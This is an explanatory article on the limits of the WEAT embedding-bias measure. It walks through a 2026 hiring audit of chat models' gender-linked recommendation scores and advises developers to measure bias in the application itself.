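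WEAT's *d* can't distinguish these cases because it divides by the spread among its own target words, not among résumés. The standard tests also compare names with pleasant words rather than with job descriptions. Similarity search is a good reason to examine cosines, but a developer can examine the relevant ones directly by changing the name on real résumés and recording how far each résumé moves.

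### A recruitment audit from 2026

Kitahara and Yamaguchi's hiring audit is a recent attempt to connect WEAT with the behaviour of chat models. The models gave recommendation scores for 20 competitively worded and 20 cooperatively worded job advertisements, knowing nothing about the candidates except gender:

| Candidate | Competitive advertisements | Cooperative advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
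| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

Only the difference for women was statistically significant, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as a penalty for women in competitive jobs. But women scored only 0.13 points below men for those jobs and 0.42 points above men for the cooperative ones. Most of the gender difference therefore comes from women's higher scores for cooperative jobs. Like *d*, the 0.82 is a difference, so it doesn't show which side it comes from.

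The study's effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 come from embedding models in the Gemma and Qwen3 families, not from the chat models, so Kitahara and Yamaguchi call them "indirect" evidence. Their plot of every advertisement's association score shows that the competitive advertisements are generally closer to male words than to female words, which the effect size *d* alone could not establish.

The job titles are another reason for caution in inferring biased behaviour from a large *d*. Their effect sizes were large (1.42 in Gemma and 1.45 in Qwen3), but the titles had no significant effect on the recommendations when shown alone.

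The results also depended on the task. When the same chat models played job seekers and rated their own interest, the female personas gave the competitive and cooperative advertisements almost equal scores (8.35 and 8.47). The advertisements were the same in both tasks, and so were their effect sizes. The difference came from the instructions to the chat models, so no single score for a set of texts can predict both results.

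### Detection, comparison and debiasing

The evidence from people best supports using WEAT to detect associations. In the four standard tests that compare attitudes towards two groups or kinds of things, WEAT correctly predicted which one people prefer. It predicted the strength of that preference much less accurately, with a correlation of 0.26, although four tests are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence.

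The evidence supports comparing raw gaps more than comparing values of *d*, and it supports studies of many topics more than rankings of a few models. Comparisons between places or periods need their own validation.

A lower WEAT score after debiasing is not evidence that a program will treat people more fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still regard intrinsic measures as "good descriptive metrics for computational social science", but advise developers to measure bias in the application itself. A developer could also repeat the researchers' experiment with one program's own data to look for a WEAT test that predicts bias in that program. This requires measuring the program's behaviour many times, so it would save work only if the developer then had many more embeddings to compare.
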